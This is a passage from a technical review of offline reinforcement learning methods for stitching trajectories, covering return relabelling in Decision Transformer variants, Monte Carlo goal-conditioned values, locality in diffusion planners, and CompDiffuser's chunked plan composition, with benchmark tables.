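Each label is the reward for that step plus either the next step's label or the learned value of the next state, whichever is larger. If the learned values are exact, the square has a value of −5, because the fastest recorded route from there to the hospital takes 5 minutes. On trip A the label at the square is −20. The learned value of −5 is larger, so it is used instead, and the label at the harbour becomes −10 − 5 = −15.

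| Choice | Observed return-to-go | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour, quick road (trip A) | −30 | −15 |
| Harbour, slow road (trip B) | −30 | −30 |
| Square, slow road (trip A) | −20 | −20 |
| Square, quick road (trip B) | −5 | −5 |

A user can now ask for a return of −15 at the harbour, and the model has an example to copy. Ten minutes later the remaining target is −5, which matches trip B's turn at the square.

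CQL suits this rule because it tends to underestimate values. If even a conservative estimate is higher than the observed return, the van could probably have done better. An overestimate does more harm than an underestimate because the rule passes it back to every earlier step.

A remaining obstacle is that Decision Transformer also takes recent history as input. A van that reaches the square by the quick road has the same history as trip A, which then took the slow road, but its target matches trip B. The network has to give the target more weight than the history, and training on these two logs doesn't teach it to do that.

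### How much relabelling helps

Yamagata and colleagues tested QDT on D4RL's ball mazes, with a reward only at the goal.

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | QDT | QDT, discounted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umaze | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

QDT beat Decision Transformer in all three mazes, but CQL, which supplied the values, did better still. Part of the gap arose because CQL discounted later rewards and the returns-to-go did not. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 200 steps away adds 1 to the return but only 0.13 to the value, so the rule often keeps the old label. Discounting the labels as well brought QDT roughly level with CQL. However, Yamagata and colleagues used a different discount for the large maze, and they tuned their settings with access to the environment, which a user with only logs would not have.

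They also ran a more direct test, removing the best trajectories from a dataset of recordings of a one-legged hopping robot. CQL generally scored higher than the best remaining trajectory. Decision Transformer never did, and QDT did so only after they had removed about 40% of the data.

These results suggest that the value function does the stitching in QDT. The sequence model helps when rewards are delayed. When Yamagata and colleagues moved all the reward to the last step of each episode, CQL failed almost completely, while QDT stayed close to Decision Transformer on most datasets. On one walking dataset, however, CQL overestimated the value of most states, and QDT scored 29.6 against Decision Transformer's 51.6. A more conservative CQL setting raised QDT's score to 46.9.

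### Conditioning on advantages

ACT, the method of Gao and colleagues, replaces the return with an *advantage*,

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

which is the amount by which an action beats the value of the state. With exact values for the best recorded behaviour, the quick road has an advantage of 0 at both the harbour and the square, and the slow road has −15 at both. The user no longer has to choose a return for the whole trip. A separate network predicts the highest advantage in the data for each state, and the program asks for that.

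Gao and colleagues learn the values by TD learning on recorded actions only, as IQL does. A number λ between 0 and 1 then sets how much of the recorded future the advantage includes. At λ = 0, the estimate is the one-step reward plus the change in value. At λ = 1, it is the whole observed return minus V(s). In the example, λ = 1 gives both roads out of the harbour an advantage of −30 + 15 = −15, so the original fault returns. Gao and colleagues note that λ = 1 is equivalent to using the return-to-go.

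ACT used λ = 0 for D4RL's ordinary walking tasks, where it had the best score of any sequence model on eight of nine datasets. Its lead over QDT is smaller than it appears in the ACT paper's table, because five of the six QDT scores there match the ones Yamagata and colleagues obtained with delayed rewards rather than on the ordinary tasks. With the ordinary scores, ACT still leads on five of the six datasets.

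For tasks with delayed rewards, Gao and colleagues switched to λ = 1, and ACT averaged 81.7, compared with 88.0 for Decision Transformer and 62.7 for IQL. So ACT can either pass values between trajectories or use whole recorded returns, but the user has to know which the task needs.

### Forgetting a poor start

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) addresses the history problem at the square. Its model, EDT, estimates the highest return that could follow each of several history lengths, then acts using the length with the highest estimate. For a van that came by the quick road, the best recorded return is −20 given the full history and −5 given only the square. EDT therefore drops the earlier history and can follow trip B.

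EDT works better with a variable history than with a permanently short one. Its scores over eight walking datasets totalled 570.3 with a variable history, 507.6 with a fixed history of 20 steps and 483.9 with a fixed history of 5. Wu and colleagues argue that a long history keeps the model steady when the current trajectory is already good.

EDT's estimates come from whole recorded returns, so they do not help at the harbour, where both roads still have a return of −30. The model can leave trip A at the square, but its estimates do not favour the quick road to the square, whereas QDT's labels do.

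Trajectory Transformer can also use a value function, because it searches over possible futures before acting. Its own reward-to-go predictions estimate how well the logged behaviour did, so they have the same fault as the labels. For AntMaze, Janner, Li and Levine instead ranked the candidate futures with a Q-function from IQL. The search can still join two trajectories only if the sequence model generates the turn that leads from one to the other.

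### Conditioning on the chance of reaching a goal

All of these methods were built around rewards. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, apply the idea to goals, and say that they do so without dynamic programming. Their method, GCReinSL, conditions on the discounted probability of reaching the goal g after taking action a in state s:

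$$Q^{\beta}(s,a,g)=p_+^{\beta}(g\mid s,a)$$

This is the occupancy from the five-state example, now with the first action specified. β stands for the behaviour that produced the logs.

A conditional variational autoencoder estimates the probability of a goal given a state and action by learning the distribution of goals that followed each state and action in the data. The training goals come from later in the same trajectory, so this is a Monte Carlo estimate. The network gives only a lower bound on the log-probability, so the program averages over many random samples to tighten the bound.

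The policy takes the estimate as an extra input. The model also learns to predict the highest estimate available in each state, which I write here as Q̂(s, g) in the combined loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert a-\pi(s,g,Q^{\beta})\rVert^2+w\,\big(Q^{\beta}(s,a,g)-\hat Q(s,g)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary cloning. In the second, the weight w is m when the estimate is above the prediction and 1 − m when it is below, with m usually 0.99. If half the recorded actions in a state have an estimate of 0 and half have 1, the prediction settles at m. As m approaches 1, the prediction approaches the highest estimate among the recorded actions. At test time, the model predicts Q̂ for the current state and goal, then outputs an action consistent with that prediction.

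On Ghugare and colleagues' mazes split into regions, GCReinSL improved both Decision Transformer and RvS in every ball maze. Averaged over tasks, it had a 77.5% chance of beating their goal relabelling in the ball mazes and a 62% chance in the ant mazes. But most success rates in the large ant maze stayed near zero. GCReinSL is also listed with the same 50% augmentation probability as the relabelling methods. If this means its training included goals from other trajectories, relabelling may explain part of the gain.

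### A more exact estimator

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QHyer*, keep the same plan but replace the estimator and the network. The new estimator is a normalising flow, a reversible network f that turns a goal into random noise with a known distribution p₀. Because each step is reversible, the program can calculate the probability exactly:

$$\log p(g\mid s,a)=\log p_0\big(f(g;s,a)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial g}\right|$$

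The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around g. QHyer trains the flow, the policy and the prediction of the highest value together.

Its network combines attention with Mamba, a type of layer that keeps a compressed summary of the past and learns how quickly to forget. On one-cube data from OGBench, the Mamba part kept about 12 steps of history when the recorded arm movements depended on earlier ones, and about 3 when they did not.

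QHyer succeeded on 84% of attempts with one cube and 56% with two, compared with 68% and 40% for GCIQL, the strongest baseline in Park and colleagues' tests. It scored 10 with three cubes and 2 with four. On the button puzzles, it scored 92 on the smallest grid and 18 on the largest, while GCIQL scored 95 and 12. The one-cube task requires little combining of behaviours, so the 16-point gain on it suggests that much of the improvement came from better control of the arm. The network also contributed, since the one-cube score fell to 74 when the model used the same flow but only attention.

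The next table gives scores on D4RL's AntMaze, averaged over two datasets for each maze size. Decision Mamba is a Decision Transformer with Mamba in place of attention.

| Method | Signal | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Observed return | 1 | 0 |
| EDT | Highest recorded return | 0 | 0 |
| Decision Mamba | Observed return | 81 | 29 |
| GCReinSL | Monte Carlo value | 50 | 34 |
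| QHyer | Monte Carlo value | 93 | 51 |
| IQL, as listed in 2025 | TD value | 81 | 53 |
| IQL, as listed in 2026 | TD value | 71 | 44 |

Lei and colleagues attribute Decision Transformer's near-zero scores to the return-to-go, which gave a useful signal for only 25% of state-action pairs in one medium-maze dataset, compared with 92% for the flow. But Decision Mamba also uses the return-to-go and scored 81 in the medium maze, so the return-to-go cannot fully explain Decision Transformer's scores. The two papers also list different scores for IQL, and on the 2025 figures IQL does slightly better than QHyer in the large maze. Since most test pairs in these mazes already occur in the training data, none of the scores measures stitching alone.

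### What a Monte Carlo estimate can supply

The claim to avoid dynamic programming is literally correct, because neither GCReinSL nor QHyer updates an estimate towards the estimated value of the next state. IQL uses the same kind of asymmetric loss, but its targets include the next state's estimated value, which is how information passes from one trajectory to another.

The example in the GCReinSL paper shows how a route that combines two logs can be lost. One log goes from s₀ through s₂ to s₃, and the other from s₁ through s₂ to the goal g. Lei and colleagues give the move from s₀ towards s₂ a probability of one half of reaching g, so conditioning on the highest probability selects it. One half is correct for a policy cloned from both logs, which turns towards g half the time at s₂. But their estimator learns from goals later in the same trajectory, and from s₀ those are only s₂ and s₃.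 A tabular estimate for g would therefore be 0, however much data the logs contained. Every other move from s₀ would also have an estimate of 0, so taking the maximum would not favour the move towards s₂.

A Monte Carlo estimate is still useful at s₂. It pools the returns of every trajectory that passes through s₂, so it can assign a higher value to the turn towards g even for an agent that arrived from s₀. However, Monte Carlo estimation does not use the value at s₂ to update the value at s₀.

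QHyer's theory has the same limit. Its main theorem bounds the gap between the learned policy and an "optimal stitched policy", but defines the best value of an action as

$$Q^{*}(s,a,g,h)=\max_{\tau:\,(s_h,a_h)=(s,a)}Q^{\beta}(\tau,g,h)$$

where τ is a single trajectory that takes action a in state s at step h. The proof also assumes that at least a fixed fraction of the recorded trajectories through each state and action achieve this best value. In the GCReinSL example, no recorded trajectory from s₀ reaches g, so the best value of every action at s₀ is 0. The policy in the theorem can change trajectories at s₂ but has no reason to go there, much like Liu and colleagues' method of asking for the highest return seen from each state.

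Unlike a table, a neural network may give a sensible estimate for a pair absent from its training data. Lei and colleagues found that the flow was the most accurate of the estimators they compared on a 5 × 5 grid. However, a single policy without memory collected all the data. A clone of that policy would make the same trips, so no pairs were missing, and the test does not settle whether the flow is accurate for pairs that are.

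The strongest evidence for such generalisation is QHyer's score of 70 in OGBench's giant ant maze after training on the stitch data. CRL, which also uses Monte Carlo estimates, scored 0 there, and HIQL scored 2. GAS, which searches a graph of states for the shortest path, scored 88. QHyer's flow represents an ant-maze goal by its two position coordinates alone, which may make it easier to extend a pattern from short trips to long ones. But QHyer and GAS differ in their whole method, so comparing them does not show whether the flow or the sequence model generalised. Training the same network once on TD values and once on Monte Carlo values would separate the two.

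## When diffusion planners recombine their data and when they copy it

Joining trajectories and correcting return labels both combine the logs before the sequence model starts training. Janner and colleagues (2022) presented Diffuser as a planner that did not need this step, and gave the example of a model that trained on straight lines and then made V-shaped plans. Clark and Shkurti (2025) tested this kind of planner on tasks that require recombination in *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?* and found that it mostly reproduced its training trajectories.

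Both results can be right, because whether a diffusion planner recombines or copies its training data depends on its network, how many trajectories it was trained on, and how it is given the start and goal.

### From noise to a plan

To make training examples for a diffusion planner, the program takes a recorded trajectory x⁽⁰⁾ and adds random noise to all its states, round after round:

$$x^{(k+1)}=x^{(k)}+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

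After enough rounds, only noise is left. A network f learns to undo one round at a time by minimising the average of

$$\lVert f(x^{(k)},k)-x^{(k-1)}\rVert^2$$

To make a plan, the program applies f repeatedly, starting from pure noise. After each round, it overwrites the first and last states with the start and the goal, a step called inpainting after the image-editing technique. In the basic version, the network receives no other information about the trip, so the start and goal affect the middle of the plan only because the network's output for each state depends on the states around it.

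In Clark and Shkurti's maze, the planner generates each plan of 128 states by removing noise over 500 rounds. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, infers the action that leads from each state to the next. They executed each plan to the end without replanning. A planner that replans every few steps can switch from one recorded trajectory to another each time, which would have hidden whether a single plan combines trajectories.

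### Counting copies

Clark and Shkurti describe each trajectory by its set of primitives, the things it accomplished. In the maze, the primitives are the intersections the agent passes. In the cube-stacking task, each primitive is a colour together with a height in the stack. Let P(τ) be the set of primitives a generated trajectory τ accomplishes when executed, and P(τᵢ) the set for training trajectory i.

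- **Memorised:** P(τ) is contained in P(τᵢ) for at least one i.
- **Novel:** no single training trajectory contains all of P(τ).
- **Complete:** P(τ) has at least as many members as every P(τᵢ). Otherwise the trajectory is partial.

An agent that follows a recorded route halfway and then hits an obstacle has produced a partial, memorised trajectory. The measure ignores order, so it may miss some recombination. For example, moving the same blocks to the same places in a new sequence still counts as memorised.

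The datasets cover only a small part of what each task allows:

| Task | What can vary | Training trajectories | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | The route from one corner to the opposite one | 316 | 705,421 |
| Well plate | Which three blocks an arm moves, and to which cells | 50 | 7,056 |
| Block stack | The order of six cubes | 100 | 720 |
| Lights | Which of 16 buttons end up on | 1,000 | 65,536 |

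The well-plate task ran in simulation and on a real robot arm. Lights simplifies OGBench's button puzzle so that each press changes only one button.

The researchers tried two standard networks, the U-Net that Janner and colleagues had used and a diffusion transformer (DiT). Both had high rates of memorisation across the tasks. In the maze, none of the U-Net's routes were new, and only 2 to 3% of the DiT's were. The U-Net still reached the far corner every time, so it would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that counted only arrivals.

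Clark and Shkurti found that raising the sampling temperature, which controls how much noise the program adds while it generates a plan, did not help. At moderate settings the share of new routes hardly changed, and at the highest setting neither network reached the corner. Stopping the training early helped somewhat, but much less than changing the network.

### Why a perfect denoiser would copy

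Copying is what the training objective rewards. Suppose the dataset holds trajectories x₁ to x_N, and x is a noisy plan with noise level σ. The estimate of the clean trajectory with the lowest average squared error is a weighted average of the recorded ones:

$$D(x)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weights add up to 1, and the recorded trajectory closest to the noisy plan gets the largest weight. As σ shrinks, that weight approaches 1, so the process ends with a copy of that trajectory.

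Image models have the same objective but produce original pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute this to two limits that keep the network from reaching the optimum. Each part of the output depends only on a small surrounding patch of the input (locality), and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it is (equivariance). The best denoiser under these limits builds a mosaic from patches of different training images. With one setting calibrated, their formulas predicted the outputs of trained convolutional networks with a median r² of about 0.95 on four image collections.

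For trajectories, the corresponding formula for the state at position k is

$$D(x)[k]=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,x_i[j],\qquad w_{ij}\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{\Omega(k)}-x_{i,\Omega(j)}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where Ω(k) is a small window of positions around k. The comparison now involves windows instead of whole trajectories, and it runs over every position j in every log.

Suppose each van log has five states:

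| Log | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First van | harbour | quay road | square | school road | school |
| Second van | mill | mill lane | square | hospital road | hospital |

A user fixes the harbour at position 1 and the hospital at position 5. The perfect denoiser compares whole trajectories, so it settles on one of the two logs, and the plan jumps at whichever endpoint that log doesn't match.

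With a window of one neighbour on each side, position 2 depends on the harbour but not the hospital, so it becomes the quay road. Position 4 depends on the hospital and becomes the hospital road. Both logs have the square in between. The result is the missing trip, produced without a value function or joined training data.

This example worked without equivariance because both vans reached the square at step 3. If the second van had reached it at step 2, its log would have the hospital road at step 3, but the new trip takes that road at step 4. A network tied to positions would have no example of the hospital road at step 4.

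Clark and Shkurti define the two properties for a denoising network M as follows. M has a *local receptive field* if its output at position k stays the same when the states outside Ω(k) change. It is *shift equivariant* if

$$M[U\tau]=U\,M[\tau]$$

for every shift U that moves all the states of a trajectory τ earlier or later by the same number of steps. For a robot arm, shift equivariance means that the network denoises a grasp in the same way at the start of a plan and near its end.

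A local network can still use the goal, because each round of denoising spreads a state's influence further along the plan. In a plan of six states with a window of three, the first state influences only the second in the first round, then the third in the next, and reaches the sixth after five rounds.

### What a U-Net's pooling does

A convolutional network applies the same small calculation, called a kernel, at every position of its input. This should give it both properties, and Janner and colleagues attributed Diffuser's recombination to its small receptive field. But a U-Net also shortens the sequence several times, by pooling neighbouring positions or skipping some, before restoring its full length.

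Keeping every second value of the sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, starting with the first, gives 0, 1, 0. If the sequence is shifted one step to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, the same positions give 0, 0, 0, and the signal is lost. A real U-Net blends neighbouring values before it discards any, so some of the signal would remain, but the output still depends on where a piece of behaviour falls relative to the positions that are kept.

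Shortening the plan also widens the receptive field. After three halvings, neighbouring positions are eight steps apart in the original plan, so even a small kernel covers a long stretch of it. Clark and Shkurti found that the U-Net's receptive field covered the whole plan. When they placed a patch of noise at two different positions in an otherwise empty sequence, the network's two outputs differed in shape.

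A transformer's architecture guarantees neither property, because any state can influence any other in a single layer and the network usually receives an encoding of each position.

To get both properties, Clark and Shkurti built Eq-Net, a convolutional network that never shortens the sequence and uses mostly small kernels. For the maze, it was about half the size of their U-Net. Eq-Net produced more novel trajectories than either standard network in all five environments where they measured novelty, and about 80% of its maze routes were new. On the manipulation tasks, it did about as well as Diffusion Policy and CompDiffuser, two methods that generate short pieces.

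### Which property matters more

To separate the effects of locality and shift equivariance, the researchers trained four models on a smaller, 5 × 5 maze. The first was a U-Net, which had neither property. The second was a U-Net that learned approximate shift equivariance from altered training data. They cut a random number of states from the start of each trajectory and repeated the last state to fill the gap. The third was an Eq-Net with added position codes, which removed its shift equivariance but kept its locality. The fourth was the ordinary Eq-Net, which had both properties.

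Eq-Net found the most new routes, followed by the local model with position codes and then the U-Net with shifted data. Locality therefore contributed more than shift equivariance. The comparison is imperfect because the shifted data gave only approximate equivariance, and the position codes gave the local model more exact information about position than a U-Net has. These two flaws bias the comparison in opposite directions.

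Varying the kernels within Eq-Net gives cleaner evidence about locality, because the rest of the design stays the same. The kernels start with a width of three and widen after every few layers. The network is more local when more layers separate these increases.

| Layers before kernels widen | New routes (%) | Mazes completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50.6 | 99.1 |
| 8 | 75.2 | 99.7 |
| 10 | 80.2 | 99.5 |
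| 12 | 86.9 | 98.4 |
| 16 | 97.0 | 96.5 |

The share of new routes nearly doubles from the least local version to the most local, but completion falls slightly at the most local end. An early version with only medium-sized kernels produced routes that had the right shape but lay slightly off the maze's corridors, so nearly all of them hit obstacles.

Novel paths are of little use unless they reach a chosen goal. Clark and Shkurti therefore recorded about 200 random walks between points on the edge of the small maze. They then had the planner generate paths between edge points that no single walk had connected, using inpainting to fix the start and goal.

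| Model | Trips completed (%) | Different successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0 | 0 |
| U-Net, shifted data | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Eq-Net, position codes (local only) | 13.39 | 11.16 |
| Eq-Net (both properties) | 83.8 | 116.8 |

Each property had little effect alone, but together they did far more than their separate effects would suggest. This is probably because the walks reached a shared intersection after different numbers of steps, so a local network can find where two pieces join but must also move the second piece to a new position in the plan.

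The test pairs were missing from the training data partly by chance, since 200 walks cannot connect every pair of edge points. A task on a real robot arm leaves less to chance because it has only three training trajectories, all written by hand. One moves a cube within one area, another does the same in a second area, and the third connects the two areas. The arm then has to pick up the cube in one area and put it down in the other. Eq-Net succeeded in 77% of its runs, while the U-Net and the DiT succeeded in none.

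### With enough trajectories, every network recombined

Janner and colleagues' planner, Diffuser, worked with a U-Net. Clark and Shkurti suspect this was because most of its tasks had thousands of training trajectories, the D4RL mazes did not require stitching, and many of the experiments used short, 32-step plans with frequent replanning.

They tested the first of these with maze datasets of between about 10 and 10,000 trajectories. Eq-Net began to recombine at about 56 trajectories, the DiT at about 560 and the U-Net at about 5,600. Around each of these points, the network completed fewer mazes, then recovered as the dataset grew. Even 5,600 trajectories are less than 1% of the possible routes, so the U-Net cannot have succeeded by memorising most of them.

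The researchers also measured how local each trained network was. For the state in the middle of a plan, they computed how strongly the network's output responded to a small change in each input state, which is the gradient

$$\left|\frac{\partial x^{(k-1)}[i]}{\partial x^{(k)}[j]}\right|$$

for output position i and input position j. They then found the width of the central window that held half of the total response, and added up these widths over all the rounds of denoising. The total generally fell as the dataset grew. The change was greatest in the later rounds, when the plan takes its exact form, and the U-Net and DiT came to resemble Eq-Net.

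This may be because, with only two training logs, starting at the harbour perfectly predicts ending at the school, and a network that can use that correlation will. Across thousands of varied trips, the correlation disappears, but the link between a state and its neighbours still holds in every log. The measurements don't prove that the narrower receptive field caused the recombination, since both could result from the larger dataset. But Eq-Net's results support a causal role, because the researchers imposed locality on it directly.

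This result is compatible with Ghugare and colleagues' finding that ten times as much data hardly helped Decision Transformer, because the two datasets differ. Clark and Shkurti's program collected maze routes by choosing at random between right and down at each intersection. Every route between the corners therefore had some chance of appearing, and a network that learns the distribution properly will generate routes it never saw. In Ghugare and colleagues' mazes, no policy crossed from one region to the next, so more logs of the same kind still left out the test pairs. The scaling result shows that a U-Net can learn how random drivers behave, but not what routes it would generate after training on a million trips by the two habitual drivers.

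### Where the start and goal enter the network

Even a network with a narrow receptive field can lose its locality if an input reaches every part of it. *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis, 2025) compares two ways of giving a planner its start and goal. Inpainting writes them into the ends of the plan. Direct conditioning feeds them to the whole network as an extra input, so every state in the plan depends on both from the first round.

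Their planner uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion. It mixes noise X₀ and a recorded trajectory X₁ in varying proportions,

$$X_t=tX_1+(1-t)X_0$$

and trains a network to predict the direction X₁ − X₀. To generate a plan, it starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps.

The training data showed a simulated robot arm moving across a cross-shaped area, always between opposite ends. The tests required plans between pairs of ends that never occurred together in that data. The researchers scored each plan by its stitching error, the squared distance between the planned ends and the requested ones.

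| Network | Inpainting | Direct conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Transformer | 0.30 | 1.73 |

The way the goal entered the model affected the error more here than the choice of network did. Switching from inpainting to direct conditioning made the error four to six times as large, while switching from the U-Net to the transformer roughly doubled it. O'Mahoney and colleagues argue that a network given both ends of the plan throughout learns to reproduce the whole trajectory that went with them, so it has nothing suitable to reproduce for a new pair. The score covers only the two ends of the plan, so it would not detect an impossible jump in the middle.

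O'Mahoney and colleagues classify the U-Net with inpainting as completely local, whereas Clark and Shkurti measured a U-Net whose receptive field covered the whole plan. The amount of data may explain the difference. O'Mahoney and colleagues collected trajectories in 10,000 parallel simulations, more than the 5,600 at which the U-Net began to recombine in the maze, although the two tasks are too different to compare the numbers exactly.

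The low error depended on both the quantity of data and the random noise that the researchers added to the arm's actions during data collection. Without the noise, the U-Net's error rose from 0.16 to 0.81. Randomising the start and goal positions instead gave an error of 0.54, pushing the arm with random forces gave 0.85, and adding the same noise value to every joint gave 1.62. O'Mahoney and colleagues think that independent noise breaks up the fixed patterns of joint positions that identify which trajectory the arm is on, so the network is less likely to stay with that trajectory after the crossing. The noise also made the plans jerky, and the researchers had to smooth them before using a real arm.

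They also tried restricting a transformer's attention so that each state could attend only to itself and its immediate neighbours. This did not work, and they could not explain why. The failure counts against a simple rule that locality is enough.

### A large study that favours transformers

Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained more than 6,000 diffusion models on D4RL and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. A transformer beat a U-Net of similar size on eight of nine maze and kitchen datasets. In the kitchen task, the first layer of the trained transformer gave more weight to distant states than to near ones, and they infer that long-range connections are crucial there.

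The two studies measured different things. D4RL's mazes hardly test stitching, so a planner that copies long routes accurately should do well on them. Lu and colleagues' planner also generates a new set of plans before each action and uses a learned critic to pick the best, so it can switch trajectories regardless of its network architecture.

The kitchen scores fit this reading. Lu and colleagues' best planner scored 94.0 on the partial data, which contains complete solutions, and 73.6 on the mixed data, which does not. A planner that completed three of the four items every time would score 75 without ever completing all four.

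The studies disagree less about networks than their headline claims suggest. In Clark and Shkurti's maze, the transformer began to recombine with a tenth as many trajectories as the U-Net needed. In the kitchen, "distant" meant about 25 recorded steps. The maze plans keep roughly one state in eight, so 25 steps there would be about three planned states, which a stack of small kernels can easily span.

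A poor score on these benchmarks is not good evidence of copying either. In a bachelor's thesis, *What's the Point of Diffusion Planning in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Lo (2025) reran Diffuser on D4RL's AntMaze and obtained 27 to 28% of the normalised return, against 73 to 80% for two simpler methods. Lo suggests that Diffuser reproduces memorised trajectories because its U-Net lacks locality and shift equivariance. But memorised trajectories should often be enough to succeed in AntMaze, and Lu and colleagues' diffusion planner averaged 83.2 there. Diffuser's low score may have another cause. Lu and colleagues found, for example, that planners which generate states and actions together, as Diffuser does, controlled the ant much less well than planners which infer the actions afterwards.

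### What a locally consistent plan can get wrong

Clark and Shkurti designed their environments to require stitching and described each state with only two or four numbers. The recorded routes in the maze pass through the same intersections, which brings the task close to exact stitching. Clark and Shkurti leave large collections of data from many tasks or many kinds of robot to future work.

Inpainting needs a goal that the program can write into the plan as a state, such as a position in a maze or an arrangement of blocks. It is less useful when the user gives an instruction in words or when many end states would satisfy the goal.

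Locality also discards information that a task may need. Clark and Shkurti discuss another group's experiment in which a robot had to move a piece of fruit to a different slot while a person interfered. A model with the full history retained the fruit's original position but could not recover from the disturbance, because no training trajectory showed both. With a short history, the model could recover but no longer had information about where the fruit had started. Combining the two models' predictions solved the task.

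A local network does not favour short routes either. It only makes each stretch of the plan resemble some stretch of the data, so a detour through the mill is as acceptable as the direct road. The completion rates in the goal-reaching maze count every arrival, regardless of the route's length. Inpainting also puts the goal at the last position, so someone has to choose the number of steps in advance. Too few steps force impossible moves into the plan, and too many make the van waste time on the way.

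Plausible short plans can combine into an impossible long one. *Coarse-to-Fine Compositional Diffusion for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) points out that when planners build a long plan from overlapping short ones, agreement at the overlaps does not determine the plan's overall structure. One short plan may take a van past a building on the left, while the next continues a route that passes it on the right. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) shows maze plans in which such mismatches produced a route through a wall.

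## Joining short generated segments into long plans

Planners that join short plans run this risk because their training data contains no trajectory long enough to copy. In OGBench's stitch datasets, each trajectory covers at most four blocks of the maze, while a test goal can be 30 blocks away.

A wider array of noise gives a longer plan, but a network trained only on starts and goals a few blocks apart has no examples of how to connect distant ones. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, which introduced the MCDC method, reports results for Decision Diffuser, a planner that generates the whole trajectory at once. Many of its plans ran directly towards the goal through the walls. After training on stitch data, it succeeded in 60% of attempts in the medium ant maze, 0.2% in the large one and none in the giant one.

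### Chunks that take shape together

Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, introduced CompDiffuser, which builds a long plan from short chunks that overlap. Let q_s be the start, q_g the goal and τ₁ to τ_K the chunks. They model the probability of the whole plan as

$$p(\tau\mid q_s,q_g)\;\propto\; p(\tau_1\mid q_s,\tau_2)\;p(\tau_K\mid\tau_{K-1},q_g)\prod_{k=2}^{K-1}p(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1},\tau_{k+1})$$

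With three chunks, this becomes

$$p(\tau_1\mid q_s,\tau_2)\;p(\tau_2\mid\tau_1,\tau_3)\;p(\tau_3\mid\tau_2,q_g)$$

In a plan of three chunks, the first has to fit the start and the second chunk, the second has to fit the first and third, and the third has to fit the second chunk and the goal. Each factor generates only a short stretch, so short recorded trajectories can serve as training examples.

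Adjacent segments are difficult to join because each depends on the other. A program could repeatedly cycle through the segments, regenerating one at a time while holding the rest fixed, but this is slow. CompDiffuser instead denoises all the segments together, and its network takes each segment's partly denoised neighbours as input.

One network does this for every chunk. To train it, the program takes a recorded segment, usually 160 steps long, and makes two copies with different random noise of the same strength. The network has to remove the noise from the first copy, using the opening and closing stretches of the second, which stand in for the overlapping ends of the two neighbouring chunks. In other training examples, an exact start or goal state replaces one of these stretches.

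Suppose a van has to drive from the harbour to a hospital, a much longer trip than any in the logs, and the plan has three segments.

1. The program fills all three chunks with noise.
2. It denoises chunk 1 slightly, given the harbour and the noisy opening of chunk 2. The first few states begin to follow the quay road, while the far end remains vague.
3. It denoises chunk 2 slightly, given the new version of chunk 1's end and the old version of chunk 3's opening.
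4. It denoises chunk 3 slightly, given the new version of chunk 2's end and the hospital.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains. The harbour's influence spreads forwards and the hospital's spreads backwards, so chunk 2 settles on a stretch of road that fits both.
6. It blends the states where two chunks overlap, with a weight that shifts gradually from the earlier chunk to the later one.

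Luo and colleagues also tried updating all the chunks at the same time in each round. For nine chunks this took 2.7 seconds instead of 5.0, but success in the giant ant maze fell from 65% to 48%. Updating the chunks backwards from the goal in each round worked about as well as updating them forwards from the start.

The program generates several plans and keeps the one whose chunks match best where they overlap. An inverse dynamics model then chooses the actions. If the agent strays too far from the plan, the program replans from the agent's current state, usually with fewer chunks.

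### How far CompDiffuser gets

The clearest evidence that CompDiffuser can stitch comes from mazes that Ghugare and colleagues split into regions. With the ball, CompDiffuser succeeded in every attempt in all three mazes. Decision Diffuser scored 0%, 30% and 0%, and no RvS or Decision Transformer model with augmented data exceeded 39% in the large maze.

The next table gives success rates on OGBench in per cent. Generative Skill Chaining (GSC) is an earlier method that averages the network's predictions where two chunks overlap. Luo and colleagues ran GSC and CompDiffuser with the same trained network, so the comparison isolates how the chunks influence each other.

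| Task | Data | Chunks | HIQL | GSC | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, medium maze | stitch | 3 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Ball, large maze | stitch | 5 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Ball, giant maze | stitch | 8 | 0 | 29 | 68 |
| Ant, medium maze | stitch | 3 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Ant, large maze | stitch | 6 | 67 | 66 | 86 |
| Ant, giant maze | stitch | 9 | 21 | 20 | 65 |
| Ant, medium maze | explore | 5 | 37 | 90 | 81 |
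| Ant, large maze | explore | 6 | 4 | 21 | 27 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | stitch | 4 | 96 | 92 | 91 |
| Humanoid, large maze | stitch | 6 | 31 | 70 | 72 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | stitch | 11 | 12 | 5 | 67 |

Simple averaging does as well as CompDiffuser with three or four chunks, but worse when a plan needs many joins. In the giant ball maze without replanning, GSC's success rate dropped from 21% with seven chunks to 0% with eleven, while CompDiffuser's stayed between 50% and 56%.

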